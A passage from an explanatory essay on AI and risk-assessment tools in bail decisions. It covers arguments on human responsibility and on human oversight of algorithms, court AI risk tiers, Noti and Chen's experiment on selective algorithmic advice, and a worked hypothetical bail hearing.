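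Part of her argument applies to bail, although it is about juries and guilt. A bail judge sits alone, decides in minutes and isn't supposed to punish anyone. But a man whom the law presumes innocent should still be able to speak to the person who may jail him. The judge can ask him an unplanned question, change her mind after hearing the answer, and explain her decision to him. An appeal court can reverse her. If a model made the decision, the county could blame the company that supplied it, which could in turn blame how the county used it.

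Chakravarti's argument doesn't show that the judge will predict better than a formula. Someone could accept all of it and still want the judge to have a good estimate of the risk. Fear of blame can also distort a judge's decisions. When a judge decides from a file without a hearing, the defendant has nobody to speak to, whether or not AI is used.

### When the human check doesn't work

Green (2021) disputes the assumption that human oversight makes an algorithm safe. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. They are bad at telling good advice from bad, and they often override the algorithm at the wrong times.

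Green thinks these policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they make a poor tool look acceptable. Suppose a county buys a tool that rates too many people as high risk. When critics complain, officials reply that judges can always disagree. When a judge follows the tool and jails someone needlessly, officials say the decision was hers, so nobody has a reason to fix the tool.

He proposes moving oversight to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

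One objection to Green's standard is that it could keep a worse system in place of a better one, because no court has to prove that its judges predict well without a tool. Public approval doesn't guarantee a good tool either, since frightened voters might approve a very harsh one. But his demand for evidence is reasonable, and Dane County's randomised trial showed that a court can meet it.

Green's argument also doesn't refute Chakravarti's. She explains why a person should be responsible, and he explains why naming that person isn't enough. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, tries to set out what else is needed in *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, published in March 2026. It counts oversight as meaningful only if the person has the relevant information, enough time, training and the authority to override the tool, and someone documents the decision and answers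 for it. The Kentucky judges who set bail by phone had the authority to override the tool but not enough time.

### Who should do what

Warren and colleagues complain that people often discuss and govern very different AI tools as if they were one technology. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) also treats such tools separately, using three hypothetical examples: software that drafts police reports, general AI tools for public defenders, and tools that classify prisoners. The council argues that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what, and how much capacity there is to supervise it. None of the examples is a bail or sentencing decision, but a bail judge may well read a police report that software drafted and hear from a defence lawyer who used AI to prepare.

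The AI policy consortium of the US National Center for State Courts sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: minimal, moderate, high and unacceptable. These levels are useful for dividing up a bail decision, although they don't always fit.

**Checking the record** is a job for software and a clerk, with the defence able to correct mistakes. Counting old convictions is tedious, and judges have no special skill at it. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) classes retrieving data from routine filings as minimal risk. That rating seems too low here, because one wrongly recorded missed court date can change the recommendation from release to bail.

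**Estimating risk** should start with a statistical tool that researchers have tested on similar people. The judge should adjust the estimate only for facts the tool leaves out. The consortium treats this use as high risk, so a person must review the output and make the decision. A language model shouldn't supply the estimate until somebody has tested its predictions against what released people did.

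**Finding disputed facts** is probably the best use for a language model. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of AI, federal magistrate judge Allison Goddard keeps a model open all day to search case records, and federal judge Xavier Rodriguez uses one to summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews with 13 judges who were early users of AI. Some used it to summarise long filings, and nearly all had concerns, such as that it might invent cases.

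Goddard and Rodriguez both refuse to use AI for decisions that need more discretion, such as bail and custody. This limit is sensible but may be harder to keep than it sounds, because an AI summary can also sway a custody decision. At a bail hearing, the model should therefore list the conflicts with page references, and both lawyers should get the same list.

**Judging credibility** should be left to the judge. AI lie detectors that work from a statement alone do little better than guessing, whereas a judge can ask questions. The consortium classes the use of AI to assess witnesses' credibility as unacceptable.

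**How much risk to tolerate** is a question of values, so a legislature or county board, never a vendor, should decide it in public and in broad terms. The judge then has to apply that decision to each case. A county board might decide that a missed hearing rarely justifies jail, but it can't know in advance that the only available witness in a particular defendant's trial is dying.

**Choosing the measure** should also stay with the judge. Software can list what is available, such as text reminders or a bus pass, but the right one depends on why this person might not return to court. Someone who forgets dates needs a reminder, while someone who sleeps in his car may need somewhere to receive one.

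The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium has become more cautious about using AI for **giving reasons**. In February 2025, its *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) classed drafting an opinion as moderate risk. By August, the consortium had moved substantive opinions to high risk and warned that even a first draft is unacceptable where it could improperly influence the final decision, including subconsciously. Bail rulings seem a clear example, and they are so short that a draft would save very little time. Once the judge has stated her own reasons, software can check that she has the dates right.

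Taken literally, the August warning might rule out risk scores too, since a score can influence a judge without her noticing. Yet the same document allows risk prediction with human review. The value of that review depends on how the court shows the judge the score.

### Testing the safeguards

One way to protect a judge's independence is to have her record her own view before she sees the score. Green considers this promising, and an earlier experiment described in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) provides some evidence. People predicted best when they made their own estimate of a defendant's risk before seeing the algorithm's. But in 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's final answer worse.

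This led Noti and Chen to test a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. They recruited 1,096 people online to estimate the risk that each of 50 real defendants would break the terms of their release. One group got no advice. People in the other four groups made their own estimate first. One of these groups then always saw the algorithm's estimate, one saw it at random times, one saw it only when a second model expected it to improve on theirs, and one saw it only when it was more accurate than theirs. A court couldn't use that last rule, because it depends on knowing what each defendant went on to do, but it gives an upper limit on how well selective advice could work.

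| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | False positive rate | Missed violations | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 36% | – |
| Always, after their own estimate | 38% | 42% | 31% |
| At random times | 39% | 44% | 68% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 23% | 51% | 74% |
| When it really was more accurate | 20% | 38% | 72% |

Of the first four methods, selective advice from the second model gave the most accurate predictions overall. Among 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would break their terms (close to the rate in the researchers' data), it would wrongly flag about 106 fewer people than always showing the estimate, but would miss about 29 more violations. That is an improvement only if missing a violation is less than about 3.7 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, which seems likely for missed hearings but not for violence.

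The last column shows that people accepted most of the advice even when it appeared at random, so advice may be more persuasive when it is rare. A judge who sees a score only occasionally could give it too much weight when it is wrong. The participants weren't judges, and the system also needs data on when advice would have helped, which courts can't collect for the people they jail. Having judges record a first view is much easier to introduce, though it won't help if they just type in any number to get to the next screen.

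Replacing labels with probabilities has less direct support. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges treated nearly identical people differently when they fell on opposite sides of a cutoff, although other things also changed at Kentucky's cutoff. Percentages would remove the sudden jump, but neither study compared them with labels, and a judge might find "20%" more alarming than "moderate". The county could add to the sheet that 80 of every 100 people with this score came back to court, but it would first have to check that this was true.

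The main argument for disclosure to the defence is fairness. Eric Loomis could check his COMPAS answers but not the formula used to score them. A defence lawyer should get the score, the answers behind it, the published method and any AI summary the judge read, early enough to use them. The consortium's February guide is vaguer, recommending only that the relevant people be told "when appropriate". That would let the court decide what to disclose, even though the defence may want to question that court's work.

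Finally, courts can keep a log like the one Fleming and Broaddus propose for prison staff, which records the AI tool's recommendation, the staff member's decision and the reason for any difference. A court could use it to check whether one judge's exceptions mostly help white defendants, or whether "flight risk" has become a stock phrase. Green cautions that the requirement to give written reasons still needs proper evaluation.

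An audit could also make judges more reluctant to release people, because only their releases can visibly go wrong. To be fair to lenient judges, auditors would have to compare judges who get similar cases, and count both the people each judge detains and the releases that go wrong.

### A hearing for the man with the laptop bag

Suppose a court adopts the safeguards that seem most useful, and the 22-year-old man with the laptop bag appears there the next morning. The officer states in her affidavit that she heard glass break, turned the corner and found him beside the car. The car's owner has reported a missing laptop but hasn't seen the bag yet. A woman who manages the laundromat opposite has come to court to say that the window was already broken when she locked up an hour earlier.

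Before the hearing, a language model searches the file and lists the conflicting accounts, with the page where each appears. It notes that the body-camera recording starts after the officer turned the corner, so the recording can't settle what she heard. The model doesn't suggest whom to believe, and both lawyers have its list.

The judge hasn't seen the risk score. She asks the woman how she knows it was the same car, and the woman says it had been blocking her delivery door all evening. The judge finds this convincing. The sound could have been a bottle, so she can set it aside without deciding that the officer lied, but she must then decide whether there is still probable cause. The man was standing by a broken window at night with a bag that he admits isn't his, and a laptop is missing. She decides that this is just enough for probable cause. Another judge might reasonably disagree and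 release him, in which case the risk score wouldn't be needed.

The judge next asks about bail. His lawyer says that he works nights at a warehouse and lives with his aunt. She enters her initial view that he has about a 25% chance of missing a court date and should be released with text reminders.

The screen shows the judge his scores only now, a 4 for missing court and a 5 for a new arrest. According to the sheet, 30 of every 100 people with a 4 have missed a court date in this county (an invented figure). The county still uses a table like Dane County's old one, so the recommendation is cash bail. His lawyer, who has the same sheet, gives the judge a hospital letter for the day he missed court last year. The clerk can't change the score, because the tool's rules count the absence anyway. But the judge can see from the published points that without the absence the defendant's scores would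 be 3 and 4, and the table would recommend release.

The prosecutor asks for $500 bail. The man has $80, so he would probably stay in jail and lose his job. The bail would only guard against a missed hearing, which the court could reschedule. The laundromat manager's evidence matters less at this stage. It weakens the case against the man, which some states let a judge consider, but it has little bearing on whether he'll turn up.

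The judge releases him, with reminders to be sent two days before each hearing and again that morning. She tells him that she has seen the recommendation for bail, that the hospital letter explains the absence that made the difference in the scores, and that he must come back even if he thinks the charge is wrong. The clerk logs the recommendation, the judge's first view, her order and her reason for it. After his next court date, the clerk will add whether he came.
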